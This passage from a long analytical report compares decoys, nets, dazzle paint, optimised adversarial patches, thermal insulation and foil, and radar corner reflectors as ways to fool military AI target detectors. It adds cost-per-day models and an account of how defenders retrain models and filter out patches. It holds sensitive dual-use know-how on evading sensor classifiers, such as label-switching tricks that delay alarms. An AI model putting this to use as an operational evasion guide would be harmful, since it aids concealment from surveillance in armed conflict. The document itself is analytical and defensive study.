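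Most of these reports come from people who make or use decoys, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Russia claimed to have destroyed at least five Patriot systems by May 2025 and as many as five more later that year, although Ukraine had received only seven batteries by October and still had working ones. Alexander and Burlison attribute the discrepancy to decoys, but Russia could also have exaggerated or counted each launcher as a system.

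Even the well-documented strikes provide almost no evidence about classifiers, because people chose the targets. Kyiv Post describes an August 2024 case in which Russian forces lost sight of an M270 rocket launcher after it fired. A drone crew then spotted what they took to be the same launcher among trees, and the Russians hit it with an Iskander-M ballistic missile. According to a Prague-based blogger, it was an Inflatech decoy. The crew were already looking for an M270 in that area, so they could have made this mistake without any software. A missile sent to fixed coordinates will also hit a decoy regardless of how a classifier would have labeled it.

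Painted aircraft are the clearest example of a decoy probably aimed at software. Satellite images showed fake fighter jets painted on the ground at Russian airfields. In RUSI's *Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields* (2024), the airpower analyst Justin Bronk said they were probably meant to divert Ukrainian attack drones that use simple cameras to recognise the shapes of aircraft. He did not report that any drone had attacked a painted jet.

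Published tests do not directly show whether decoys fool image classifiers. Pichler, Hueber and Hennequin (2022), in *Investigating sanitized and controlled image dataset to train deep convolutional neural networks*, trained a network using only miniature models of military vehicles and found that it could detect and classify real ones outdoors. This suggests that a network trained on real vehicles may well accept a good replica, but that is the reverse of what the study tested, and a detector might still reject wrinkled fabric or a barrel held up by rods. *Experimental Evaluation of Camouflage Effectiveness*, a pilot field study, included decoy mortar positions but tested them against artillery reconnaissance sensors, optical devices and the naked eye.

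In June 2026 the Danish armed forces and ICEYE, a radar satellite operator, tested decoys against the company's satellites. ICEYE's *What Danish military training revealed about SAR and decoys* says that a decoy that looks like a tank to the eye can look like something else entirely in a radar image. None of these studies reports how often a trained detector accepts a decoy compared with the real vehicle under the same conditions, which is the figure a buyer needs.

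Anyone who measures that figure has to control for the surroundings. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a radar classifier still identified 40 types of civilian vehicle with 63.3% accuracy after the researchers had removed the vehicle from the images. Guessing would be right about 2.5% of the time. The classifier had learned to associate vehicles with the ground around them. If a test team parks real tanks in one field and inflatable ones in another, a similar classifier could tell them apart by the fields. The team should swap the two groups and repeat the flight.

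### Comparing decoys with concealment

A net makes the enemy less likely to find a vehicle, while decoys make the enemy more likely to attack something else. A buyer can compare them by the chance that a single strike falls on the real vehicle. Let *k* be the number of decoys around one real vehicle. Let *p* be the rate at which the enemy accepts a decoy as a target, divided by the rate at which it accepts the real vehicle. The real vehicle then has a weight of 1 and each decoy a weight of *p*. If the enemy chooses in proportion to these weights, the chance of choosing the real vehicle is

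1 / (1 + *k* × *p*).

With three decoys and *p* = 0.8, that is 1 ÷ 3.4, or about 29%.

| Number of decoys | *p* = 0.2 | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 67% | 56% |
| 3 | 63% | 40% | 29% |
| 10 | 33% | 17% | 11% |
| 30 | 14% | 6% | 4% |

A net that hides a vehicle from 71% of otherwise certain strikes protects it as well as three decoys with *p* = 0.8. Matching a net that hides the vehicle with probability *h* takes *h* / (*p* × (1 − *h*)) decoys. If the net works 90% of the time and *p* is still 0.8, the formula gives 11.25, so the force needs 12 decoys. At $2,410 for each complete position, three decoys cost $7,230 and twelve cost $28,920, compared with $1,500 for the net.

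Nets and decoys also work well together. Suppose the enemy accepts a netted howitzer as a target 40% of the time and more visible decoys 80% of the time. Then *p* is 2, and with three decoys the chance that a strike falls on the real gun drops to 14%.

An anonymous Ukrainian decoy supplier told Ukrainska Pravda that military experts say proper use of decoys can reduce equipment losses by 30% to 50%. In the formula, a 50% reduction corresponds to one perfect decoy per real weapon. That is consistent with the BBC's report that half or more of some weapon types in Ukraine are fakes, but neither figure comes with data.

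The formula assumes that the enemy makes one strike, always attacks something, and judges each decoy separately. The last assumption doesn't hold for identical decoys, because a detector that rejects one will probably reject them all. If there is an 80% chance that all three pass and a 20% chance that all three fail, the risk to the real vehicle is 0.8 × ¼ + 0.2, or 40%. With 30 identical copies the risk is still 23%, compared with 4% in the table. Oleksandr Kamyshin, then Ukraine's minister of strategic industries, suggested protecting a new type of howitzer with three inflatable, three plywood and three high-precision copies. Such a mixture makes it less likely that one flaw will expose every fake.

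The risk also depends on how the enemy chooses its target. If it first sorts real from fake and then picks at random among the objects it judged real, the risk with three decoys is 31% rather than the formula's 29% at *p* = 0.8, and 74% rather than 63% at *p* = 0.2. The formula therefore overstates the protection that poor decoys give.

An enemy with plenty of cheap drones can keep attacking. If it chooses a target afresh for each strike, at the original odds, its chance of hitting the real vehicle at least once is 50% after two strikes and 75% after four. By then the decoys may have given the crew enough time to leave. A howitzer can give away its position immediately by firing, and *p* then falls towards zero for every silent decoy nearby.

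Decoys can increase the danger to real equipment. The anonymous supplier shares the concern in the U.S. Army manual that careless use makes the enemy search harder. Suppose a well-hidden gun with no decoys has a 20% chance of being found and attacked. If three conspicuous decoys make a strike on the area certain, and the enemy's closer search finds the gun, its risk rises to 29%.

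## Deceiving thermal cameras, radar and several sensors at once

Stripes, printed patches and computed camouflage change an object's colours, but thermal cameras and radar do not measure colour. Some decoy-makers therefore add heaters and metal reflectors to their fakes. Hiding a real vehicle or soldier from these sensors also requires different materials.

### Why paint does little against heat and radar sensors

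A thermal camera measures the infrared radiation that comes from a surface, usually at wavelengths of 8 to 14 micrometres. Some of it is the surface's own heat emission, which depends on its temperature and its emissivity (how much it emits compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature). The rest is radiation from the surroundings that the surface reflects. The apparent temperature *T*ₐ in the image is roughly given by

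*T*ₐ⁴ = *ε* × *T*⁴ + (1 − *ε*) × *T*ₛ⁴,

where *ε* is the emissivity, *T* the surface temperature and *T*ₛ the temperature of the surroundings, both in kelvin.

Suppose a truck's engine has warmed the bonnet to 60 °C on a 15 °C day. Ordinary paint has an emissivity of about 0.90 to 0.95, so the bonnet appears to a thermal camera to be 56 to 58 °C whether it is green, white or striped. Paper behaves much the same. Bare aluminium foil has an emissivity of about 0.05 and would make the bonnet appear to be about 18 °C. Painting the foil to hide its shine would undo most of this reduction, because the camera would then record the paint's emission. Colour has some indirect effect in sunshine, because dark stripes warm up more than white ones, but this fades after dark.

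Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out microwave pulses from a moving aircraft or satellite and combines the echoes collected along the flight path into one image. It works at night and through cloud. Vehicles usually appear bright because they have smooth metal surfaces and many right angles. At a typical frequency of 9.6 gigahertz, the wavelength is 3.1 centimetres, about 300 times the thickness of a coat of paint, so ordinary paint and paper barely affect the echo. Radar-absorbing paint exists, but Zhang and colleagues consider it too expensive for most ground targets. Deceiving the radar therefore requires adding strong reflectors or putting the vehicle behind something that blocks the pulses.

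### Insulation and foil against thermal detectors

Recent thermal experiments have mostly tried to hide people. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, attached squares of aerogel, a light insulating material, to the inside of a thin sun-protection coat. The squares keep body heat from reaching the outer fabric, so they appear as dark patches in a thermal image, while the coat looks ordinary to the eye. The team used a computer search to position and angle 36 squares, each six centimetres wide, to lower the scores of a YOLOv9 detector whose parameters they had. The search took about six hours on a server with eight gaming graphics cards.

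The team filmed volunteers from 3, 5 and 7 metres as they turned on the spot. The detector missed people in the optimised coat 80% of the time indoors and 77% outdoors. The rates were 27% and 23% when the squares were placed at random, and 7% and 8% in ordinary clothes. Arranging the squares therefore added about 54 percentage points, while the insulation alone added only 15 to 19. More insulation doesn't necessarily help. In simulation, 60 squares worked slightly less well than 36, and in the team's earlier work, fully insulated clothing had only a weak effect, perhaps because a person who looks uniformly cold still has a human outline.

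The aerogel costs about $6 a coat, assuming a price of $100 a sheet. The team bought a sheet 1.5 metres square, which yields 625 squares, enough for 17 coats. Labour can cost far more, since an earlier garment by the same group took seven people 15 days to make. Besides the aerogel, the new one needs only tape, thread and an existing coat.

The coat's success rate stayed above 78% out to 8 metres and then dropped quickly. To look as large from 100 metres as they do from 8 metres through the same lens, the squares would have to be 75 centimetres wide. Squares that size wouldn't fit on a coat, but a dozen would cover only about 40% of one side of a truck. The coat also works poorly in air above about 30 °C, when the aerogel is nearly as warm as the wearer. Its success rate fell from 81% to 61% when the wearer crossed their arms.

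In *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026), cold patches hid people from YOLOv3 every time at 4.8 to 6 metres and more than 85% of the time at 8.4 metres.

A pattern that works against one background may fail against another. In *AdvDyn*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) at China's National University of Defense Technology made patches for the upper body from aluminium foil and insulating tape. They also built a panel of 24 cells whose emissivity changes under a small voltage, so the wearer can switch patterns. The table shows how often each pattern hid a person from the detector.

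| Pattern | Indoors | Field | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foil, general design | 94% | 82% | 53% |
| Foil, designed for the field | 93% | 91% | 31% |
| Foil, designed for the city | 94% | 69% | 80% |
| Switchable panel, field pattern | Not reported | 82% | 42% |
| Switchable panel, city pattern | Not reported | 69% | 56% |

The field design hid people only 31% of the time in the city, although it used the same materials as the city design. Switching the panel to the right pattern improved its results by about 14 points in each setting, but two separate foil patches worked better and would cost far less. The panel has a coarser grid and produces a contrast of only 2 to 3 °C. The abstract reports success rates of up to 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the panel itself did not exceed 82%.

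These results don't show how well a similar pattern would hide a truck. A person's temperature stays fairly steady, but a truck's engine, exhaust and tyres can warm by tens of degrees during a drive. A pattern computed for a cold truck may no longer match it after half an hour of driving. Any foil over the engine must also not trap its heat.

### Corner reflectors against radar

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, which send a radar pulse back the way it came. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a foot-wide reflector can have a radar cross section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure nearby objects. The echo grows with the fourth power of the reflector's width, so doubling the width makes the echo 16 times as strong.

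A 2022 study simulated the effect of radar reflectors on a detector trained to find and identify ten types of military vehicle. It used an existing public dataset that places radar images of the vehicles, from the US MSTAR collection, in larger radar scenes. The detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 57% without reflectors and 32% with one at the centre of each vehicle. Scattering reflectors at random over the scene left mAP at 57%. Retraining the detector on vehicles with central reflectors restored mAP to 56%, so the defender could undo this attack with a software update. However, the retraining result covers only reflectors in that position, and a deceiver could move them.

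Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, used a computer to search for better positions. They simulated four reflectors with 30-centimetre plates on and around a vehicle. Each faced a different quarter of the compass, so at least one would return a strong echo wherever the radar was. The attacker knew the classifier's parameters but not the radar's viewing angle. The optimised arrangement made the classifier mislabel 69.1% of the images it had labelled correctly without reflectors, compared with 7.4% for random positions. Three reflectors achieved 40.7%, and eight achieved 82.2%.

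These figures may overstate the military value of the method. The classifier only labelled cropped images with a vehicle near the centre, so the study does not show whether a detector would still find the vehicle. Any wrong label also counted as a success, even one that would help the crew very little, such as labelling a T-72 tank as a T-62.

Four reflectors would cost only $160, assuming $40 each. Placing them could cost more, since one optimised layout specifies positions to the centimetre and angles to a tenth of a degree. The crew would have to repeat this work for any reflectors on the ground after every move.

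Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has validated such an attack from start to finish in a real flight, and no published flight test seems to have followed. The Danish decoy trial with ICEYE's satellites did not provide that validation either.

### Clothing that works against two cameras

An obvious defence is to add a second sensor. In 2022 Zhang and colleagues argued that combining several types of sensor would probably defeat adversarial attacks, which at the time worked against only one type. Researchers have since shown that one garment can hide a person from both visible-light and thermal cameras at close range.

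It is hard to deceive a visible-light camera and a thermal camera with the same material, because aluminium film changes the thermal image but covers any pattern printed beneath it. One earlier design used transparent film instead, but that blocked 30% of the light. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divided a shirt and trousers into 25-millimetre squares and used a computer to choose which to print and which to cover with film. They photographed volunteers from 2 to 15 metres with a phone and a thermal camera.

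They designed clothing for each of several detectors. Early fusion combines the two images before detection, middle fusion combines features the network extracts from each image, and late fusion combines the two sets of detections. They also tested separate detectors for each camera. The table shows how often each detector missed the wearer.

| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Optimised pattern |
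|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15% | 16% | 74% |
| Middle fusion | 20% | 22% | 77% |
| Late fusion | 15% | 15% | 79% |
| Visible camera alone | 9% | 9% | 61% |
| Thermal camera alone | 12% | 10% | 64% |

The random pattern made almost no difference, so nearly all of the effect came from the optimisation. Combining the cameras did not stop the attack, but the detectors were different, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of fusion.

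The separate figures for each camera do not measure how often both missed the wearer at once. If their errors were independent, both would miss 39% of the time (0.61 × 0.64). The true figure could be from 26% to 61%, depending on how much the errors overlapped. A test team should therefore record each sensor's result for every frame or pass, not just each sensor's average.

An attacker may not need to know which kind of fusion the defender uses. In digital tests, a pattern designed only for the early-fusion detector hid people from the late-fusion one 11% of the time. A pattern designed for all the detectors together hid people from each of them at least 96% of the time, and from four other systems 76% to 99% of the time.

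*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes a black T-shirt that uses one heating layer to affect both visible-light and thermal cameras. The shirt's dye turns transparent at about 30 °C, revealing a printed pattern within 50 seconds, while the heating pads form a warm shape in the thermal image. The team reports success rates above 80% in physical tests.

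The shirt needs power for as long as the pattern has to stay visible. The pads can draw up to 0.4 watts per square centimetre, so the largest patch, 50 by 50 centimetres, could draw 1,000 watts. Keeping it at 35 °C in a 20 °C room would take much less, perhaps 40 watts, which a 100-watt-hour power bank could supply for two and a half hours. On a hot day, the dye could turn transparent without heating.

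Deceiving a camera and a radar at once seems harder than deceiving either one alone. A printed pattern barely affects radar, and corner reflectors on a truck would be easy to notice in a photograph.

### Does a second sensor double the bill?

The number of sensors a deceiver must defeat to hide a truck depends on how the software combines their detections. If it raises an alarm when either of two sensors finds a target, the deceiver has to defeat both. Defeating one is enough if the software raises an alarm only when both sensors detect the truck.

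The next table uses invented detection rates and assumes that the sensors err independently. The printed film costs $1,600 a truck, as estimated earlier, and the foil panels are assumed to cost $800.

| Treatment | Cost | Camera finds truck | Thermal camera finds truck | Alarm if either finds it | Alarm only if both find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 90% | 80% | 98% | 72% |
| Printed film | $1,600 | 30% | 80% | 86% | 24% |
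| Foil panels | $800 | 90% | 20% | 92% | 18% |
| Film and foil | $2,400 | 30% | 20% | 44% | 6% |

The chance that at least one sensor detects the untreated truck is 1 − (0.1 × 0.2), or 98%, and the chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%.

The cost per hidden truck should exclude trucks that the system would have missed without the treatment. Against the ordinary camera alone, film raises the share of hidden trucks from 10% to 70%. At $1,600 per treated truck, each additional hidden truck therefore costs about $2,700 ($1,600 ÷ 0.60).

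If either sensor can raise the alarm, using film or foil alone costs about $13,300 per additional hidden truck, while using both costs about $4,400 ($2,400 ÷ 0.54). Adding the thermal camera therefore raises the deceiver's lowest cost by about two-thirds. It would double that cost if the second material were more expensive or less effective.

If both sensors must detect a truck before the system reports it, the deceiver can attack whichever sensor is cheaper to defeat. Foil alone hides an additional 54% of trucks, at about $1,500 each. Adding the thermal camera therefore cuts the deceiver's cost nearly in half. The two-sensor system also misses 28% of untreated trucks, while the ordinary camera alone misses 10%.

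The effect is reversed for decoys. Suppose an ordinary camera classifies a plywood howitzer as real 80% of the time, but a thermal camera does so only 10% of the time because the decoy is cold. The decoy triggers an alarm 82% of the time if either sensor is enough and 8% if both must agree. Adding a heater that raises the thermal camera's rate to 70% increases that 8% to 56%. Requiring agreement therefore makes the decoy-maker pay to imitate a vehicle's heat as well as its appearance, but it also makes real vehicles cheaper to hide. A buyer concerned about both decoys and hidden vehicles needs a separate cost estimate for each.

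One method may also defeat several sensors. Parking under a concrete bridge hides a truck from an overhead camera, a thermal camera and radar, with no special material. Sensors can also fail together by chance. If the two cameras tend to miss the truck with film and foil at the same time, the probability that at least one finds it could fall from 44% to 30%.

### How an Uber test car lost track of a pedestrian

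Real fusion software is more complicated than these two rules, and it can fail to use good evidence. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Zhang and colleagues used the US National Transportation Safety Board's report to examine the crash as a warning for military systems.

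In their reading, two of the three sensor systems failed to identify the pedestrian correctly, so a majority vote would have failed too. The camera did not detect her until two seconds before the impact, although investigators judged the road adequately lit. Nobody was trying to deceive the car, but a case that was unusual for one sensor was also unusual for another.

The software also changed the pedestrian's classification at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the collision. Each time, it treated her as a new object and deleted her earlier positions, so it had too little history to predict that she would cross the car's path. It also treated anything it labelled "other" as stationary. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. The safety board reported that the updated system would have prevented the collision.

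A deceiver could exploit the same flaw without hiding anything. For example, a military system might raise an alarm only after labelling an object "truck" in ten consecutive frames. If a cheap pattern made the label switch at random between "truck" and "building", with equal odds in each frame, the system would take an average of 2,046 frames to raise the alarm, or 68 seconds at 30 frames per second. Software that counted ten detections at the same place, whatever the label, would raise it after a third of a second. If each label lasted for several frames, the first system would respond sooner, but the pattern could still delay the alarm.

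Zhang and colleagues recommend software that keeps a running record of nearby objects and matches each new detection to that record, regardless of the detection's label. A pattern that only causes wrong labels would then no longer erase the truck's track.

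## Comparing the methods by cost and by how long they work

The table compares five ways a force could protect a hundred trucks: printed patches, nets, stripes, computed patterns and decoys. It uses the prices and trial results from the earlier sections. The patch column assumes that the deceiver gets a copy of the detector for free, and "unknown" means there is no usable published figure.

| | Printed patch | Net | Dazzle paint | Optimised pattern over the whole vehicle | Decoy |
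|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design cost | About $23,000 | None for a standard net | Close to none | Unknown | Low for plywood, otherwise unknown |
| Unit cost | $35 on paper, $300 on vinyl | $1,500, plus labour at every move | $150 | $1,600 | $26 to $100,000 |
| Knowledge needed | The model's parameters, or a close stand-in | None | A guess at the training images | The parameters, or several stand-ins | What the real weapon looks like |
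| Access needed for testing | A detector, a drone and a site | None | None | A detector and a full-size vehicle | None |
| Effect on the model | 25% to 80% off the confidence score in field trials | Unknown for vehicles | Unknown | Large in simulation and on model cars | Unknown |
| Effect on human observers | Draws attention | Hides the vehicle | Draws attention | Unknown | Has drawn many strikes |
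| Range | 40 to 60 m at sites known in advance; about 30 m at best in RAND's flights | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown at full size | From 25 m, by users' and makers' accounts |
| Strength of evidence | Moderate: a few full-size trials | Long military use, but little testing on detectors | Expert opinion | Simulation and scale models | Good for people, weak for classifiers |

Nets, dazzle paint and decoys are the methods that need no access to a detector, but their effect on the model is unknown. Researchers mostly measure patterns they have computed themselves. A buyer who considers only measured effects will therefore overlook the methods an opponent can adopt most easily.

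The published results for computed patterns may also be too favourable. Zhang and colleagues reproduced many published attacks but failed with others, and they suspect that some papers report hand-picked examples.

The table does not show how long each method works. A printed pattern loses most of its value once the defender's software has been trained to recognise it, even if the vinyl is undamaged. Two patterns with the same price can therefore differ greatly in cost per day of use if one works for a week and the other for a year.

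### How the defender catches up

Zhang and colleagues compare the contest to the struggle over radio and radar in the Second World War, in which each side kept finding ways to defeat the other's devices. Success depended on how fast a side noticed, withdrew the defeated device and issued a new one. Their time estimates for military AI cover three broad stages, which the next table divides into five steps.

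| Step | What the defender does | RAND's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Discovers that the detector is missing real targets | Highly variable |
| Collect | Gathers and labels images of the new pattern | Days to weeks for these three steps together |
| Retrain | Adjusts the model on old and new images | |
| Check | Tests for missed targets and new false alarms | |
| Deploy | Sends out the new model and tells its users | Hours for the software, weeks to train people |

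Noticing the deception is the hardest step to predict. Zhang and colleagues say it depends on luck, how often people spot-check the results, and statistical alerts. A successful hiding attack produces no alarm, so nothing on the operator's screen looks wrong.

A force can make a pattern last longer by using it sparingly, because reviewers then take longer to find a vehicle the software missed. In a hypothetical example, reviewers recheck 1% of the video in which the software found nothing. They will find a missed truck after about five days on average if the software misses 20 patched trucks a day, and after about 50 days if it misses two a day. Sparing use doesn't help if the force's own side publishes the pattern, as pro-Russian bloggers did with the striped trucks in May 2026.

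Humphreys expected retraining against dazzle paint to take thousands of images. The defender needs these to show different trucks, roads, angles and weather, so filming one truck isn't enough. A two-minute video at 30 frames per second contains 3,600 frames, but they all show the same truck in the same light. The defender can save time by adding the pattern digitally to photographs it already has.

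Ukraine has an unusually large supply of such material. UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?* reports that unmanned systems along the front provide more than 50,000 video streams a month, with new training data added daily. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine’s Exclusive War Data Trains AI* reports that developers can train on millions of labelled frames by sending their code to a secure platform, but cannot copy the footage. Militarnyi's *Russia Gives Drone Developers Access to a Large Video Dataset* reports that Russia has built a similar service for its own drone developers. Ukrainian camouflage therefore faces the same problem.

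The best published figure for how quickly Ukraine updates a classifier is for Zvook, a network of listening stations that recognises drones and missiles by their sound. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Washington research institute CSIS, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings of a new type of drone to train the model, and then upgrades all the stations remotely.

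Updating a camera model could take longer, because a striped truck looks different from every side, while a drone sounds much the same on every flight. Zvook's stations are also fixed and connected to a network, whereas someone may have to update stored attack drones by hand. CSIS reports that Ukrainian engineers frequently retrain their image models to deal with decoys and camouflage, but doesn't say exactly how often.

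Ukrainian developers shorten the retraining step by using many small models, each for a particular kind of footage, instead of one large one. A CSIS researcher quoted in Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians* says the small models are much cheaper and easier to update, but a new pattern may require changes to several of them.

### What an update costs the defender

Labelling takes a lot of labour. CSIS reports that Ukraine's defence ministry lacked the staff to label its own footage and relied on volunteers and private companies, which needed common rules to make their labels match.

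No published source gives the price of an update, so the following figures are invented. Labelling 3,000 images at two minutes each takes 100 hours, or $1,500 at $15 an hour. A week of an engineer's time costs $4,000, and a test flight to check the new model costs $5,000. The total is $10,500, enough to repaint 70 trucks at $150 each, so a force that has to repaint more than 70 after every update spends more per round than the defender. The defender also loses the targets it misses before the update, which could be worth far more than the update itself.

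Retraining can also cause false alarms on civilian objects if the detector learns too general a rule, such as "stripes mean military". The experts who warned about school buses and company logos were describing this problem. RFE/RL notes that Ukrainian drones have attacked trucks on roads that civilian and military vehicles share.

For example, suppose 100 striped military trucks and 5,000 civilian vehicles use a road each day. Before retraining, the detector finds 30% of the military trucks and falsely flags 0.1% of the civilian vehicles, which gives 30 correct alarms and 5 false ones. Retraining increases the two rates to 80% and 0.5%, or 80 correct alarms and 25 false ones. The share of alarms caused by civilian vehicles therefore rises from one in seven to almost one in four, which readers wouldn't learn from the improvement from 30% to 80% alone.

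The check before deployment therefore needs pictures of civilian vehicles whose markings resemble the new camouflage, such as lorries with bold lettering or striped road-maintenance vehicles. Ukraine's Avengers team, which builds image-recognition software for the defence ministry, keeps a separate set of test images. According to CSIS, the images for a given Russian tank include it in other colours, under camouflage, in bushes or behind anti-drone nets. Pictures of hidden tanks mainly help measure how many tanks the model misses. CSIS describes the set as a way to assess false positives, but measuring those requires pictures without tanks.

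### Software that finds and removes patches

A defender can also add software that looks for patches of any kind and removes them before the image reaches the detector. If the software works on new patterns, the defender doesn't have to notice each one and collect images of it, and a patch could fail on the first day it is used.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 such defences. Some use a second model trained to recognise patches. Others smooth areas where the colours change unusually sharply, or look for areas that differ statistically from ordinary pictures. Once the software has located a patch, blacking it out in the image usually works well.

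The team used 13 attack methods to compute 94 patches, with full knowledge of the 11 detectors being attacked, and pasted the patches onto photographs of people. The table shows the average precision (AP) for detecting people under four of the defences, averaged over the detectors.

| Defence | Average AP | Lowest AP | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | Not reported | None |
| NutNet | 77% | 56% | 0.07 seconds |
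| PAD | 76% | 41% | About 30 seconds |
| NAPGuard | 76% | 47% | 0.46 seconds |
| SAC | 61% | 21% | 0.04 seconds |

NutNet and PAD restore detection about equally well on average, but PAD is far too slow for live video. NutNet can process about 14 images a second, enough for every third frame of video at 30 frames a second, though a drone's small computer would probably run it more slowly.

NAPGuard located patches most accurately, but NutNet stopped more attacks from succeeding. So when a supplier claims that its software finds 95% of patches, a buyer still doesn't know how many people or trucks the detector will find afterwards.

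Zheng and colleagues also printed 30 patches and photographed them with a phone from up to 9 metres away, in different light and from different angles. The patches became less effective in brighter light and at greater distances, with the detector's average precision rising from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back. The defences performed worst when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. Most defences that had worked on digital images also worked on the printed patches. PAD did worse than many others because it tended to mistake people for patches and remove them from the picture, which on a battlefield would hide enemy soldiers even if they had spent nothing on patches.

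An attacker might respond with a patch that looks like a natural picture. The defences improved detection only slightly against two such designs, partly because these patches had little effect on detection even without a defence. Undefended, AP was 71% to 73% with the natural-looking patches and 34% to 44% with three that were more garish. With NutNet, it was about 81% with the natural-looking patches and 68% to 80% with the garish ones. An attacker facing NutNet would therefore do at least as well with a garish patch, although people would notice it more easily.

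Retraining the defences on a wider range of patches made them much stronger. Two of the designs used to test them were not in the new training images. Against one of these, retraining raised AP from 4% to 71% with SAC, but only from 18% to 22% with Adyolo. Zhang and colleagues call it "often trivial" to update a model against a specific attack once the defender has discovered it, but Adyolo's result shows that an updated defence may still fail against a new pattern.

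An attacker who knows which defence is running can also design an attack to bypass it. Zheng and colleagues found SAC easy to bypass like this, while PAD held up well because it relies on a large and complex model that is hard to optimise against. Two other defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but only for a limited number and size of patches. In a test with one patch per image, they reached an AP of 69% on YOLOv3, compared with 87% for NutNet.

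All these tests used pictures of people, many at close range. IQT, a US investment organisation that works with the intelligence agencies, tested whether patches in overhead images are easy to detect. Its researchers pasted ten patches from published papers onto 1,667 satellite image tiles at random sizes and positions, trained a detector to find them, and tested it on 1,029 other images. The detector's F1 score, which combines missed patches and false alarms into one number, was 0.999 out of 1.

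The detector was trained and tested on the same ten patch designs, so that near-perfect score doesn't show that it would find a new one. The patches were also digital, without the blur, dirt or shadow of a real sheet on a wing. The study is still good evidence that a force should not reuse a published patch or keep using one that the defender has photographed.

As with the stripes, a known patch can be worse than none, because the defender can set an alarm for the pattern itself.

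### Cost per vehicle per day

Lifetime can be included in the price with a simple formula:

cost per vehicle per day = (design cost ÷ number of vehicles + unit cost) ÷ days of useful life.

The following figures are invented. A patch costs $20,000 to design, 100 vehicles share the design, and each print costs $150, so the total is $350 per vehicle. If the defender's update makes the patch useless after 14 days, that comes to $25 per vehicle per day. A net that costs $2,000 and lasts a year comes to about $5.50 a day, even though its purchase price is more than 13 times that of a print.

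The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Patch, per day | Net, per day | Cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $25 | $5.50 | Net |
| 1,000 vehicles share the design | $12 | $5.50 | Net |
| Weather ruins each print after 7 days | $36 | $5.50 | Net |
| The attacker must first steal the model for $2 million | $1,454 | $5.50 | Net |
| The patch works for 90 days | $3.90 | $5.50 | Patch |
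| The net lasts only 60 days | $25 | $33 | Patch |
| The crew moves the net twice a day, at $60 for labour | $25 | $65.50 | Patch |

The patch becomes cheaper than the net if the patch works for more than 64 days or the net lasts fewer than 80 days. Spreading the design cost over more vehicles can't make the patch cheaper than the net by itself, because each patch costs $150 to print, which is almost $11 a day over 14 days.

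The assumed cost of labour is the assumption most likely to reverse the ranking in practice. If each move takes $30 of labour, the net loses its advantage once the crew moves it more than about twice every three days. A supply truck moves far more often, while a command post may stay in place for a week. A force could therefore sensibly use nets for its command posts and look for something cheaper for its trucks.

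The number of vehicles also affects how long a patch works. In the spot-check example, reviewers needed five days to find one of the 20 trucks missed each day. If the fleet has 100 trucks and an update takes another nine days, the patch works for 14 days and costs $25 per truck per day. With 1,000 trucks, the software misses 200 a day and reviewers find one within about half a day, so the patch works for 9.5 days and costs about $18 per truck per day. That is still less than for the smaller fleet, but more than the $12 in the table.

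The patch might also protect more trucks than the net. At the starting figures, it would have to hide about 4.6 times as many additional trucks as the net to cost the same per hidden truck. How many additional trucks the net hides is unknown, but if it hides an extra 15%, the patch must hide an extra 68%.

Dazzle paint costs $150 and almost nothing to design. The stripes would have to work for 27 days to match the net's daily cost. Newdick reported two distinct designs within days of the first photographs. If the painters changed designs every week, the paint would cost about $21 a day. They could also paint every truck differently from the start at no extra cost, which would make it harder for the defender to learn the pattern.

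The $35 sheet of random colours may be the best bargain of all, at $2.50 a day over 14 days.

Nets may not keep their full effect for a year either. The Avengers team already tests its models on netted tanks, so Ukrainian software may be learning to find them. Even then, a net can still hide a vehicle from people, whereas a patch is useless once the software has learned to recognise it.

Dividing price by days of use makes a decoy look like a waste of money if a missile destroys it on its first day, even though it has done its job. The cost per enemy strike absorbed is a better measure, along with the price of the weapon the enemy used up.

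### Are the simple methods really cheaper and better?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. They say simpler methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective.

Their most direct comparison uses sound. Armies can use software to identify who is speaking in an intercepted radio message, and the speaker may want to prevent this. The team ran recordings of 100 Mandarin speakers through a public speaker-recognition model, first unchanged and then after four kinds of alteration.

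| Alteration | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Optimised noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

The optimised noise came from a well-known attack that causes errors by adding a faint sound computed from the model's parameters. Computing it took about a minute for each second of speech. Static and a lower sampling rate (the number of measurements per second in a digital recording) require no knowledge of the model, yet they reduced its accuracy much more. Lowering the sampling rate by just 10% noticeably reduced accuracy without an audible difference. The optimised noise also stopped working when the team played it into a microphone and transmitted it by radio.

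The comparison was unfair to the optimised attack, however, because Zhang and colleagues used it against software that identifies speakers, and it was designed to fool software that turns speech into text. An attack computed to fool speaker identification would probably have done better. They mention one, FAKEBOB, which needs only queries to the model and succeeded in 70% to 100% of over-the-air tests, though in quiet laboratories.

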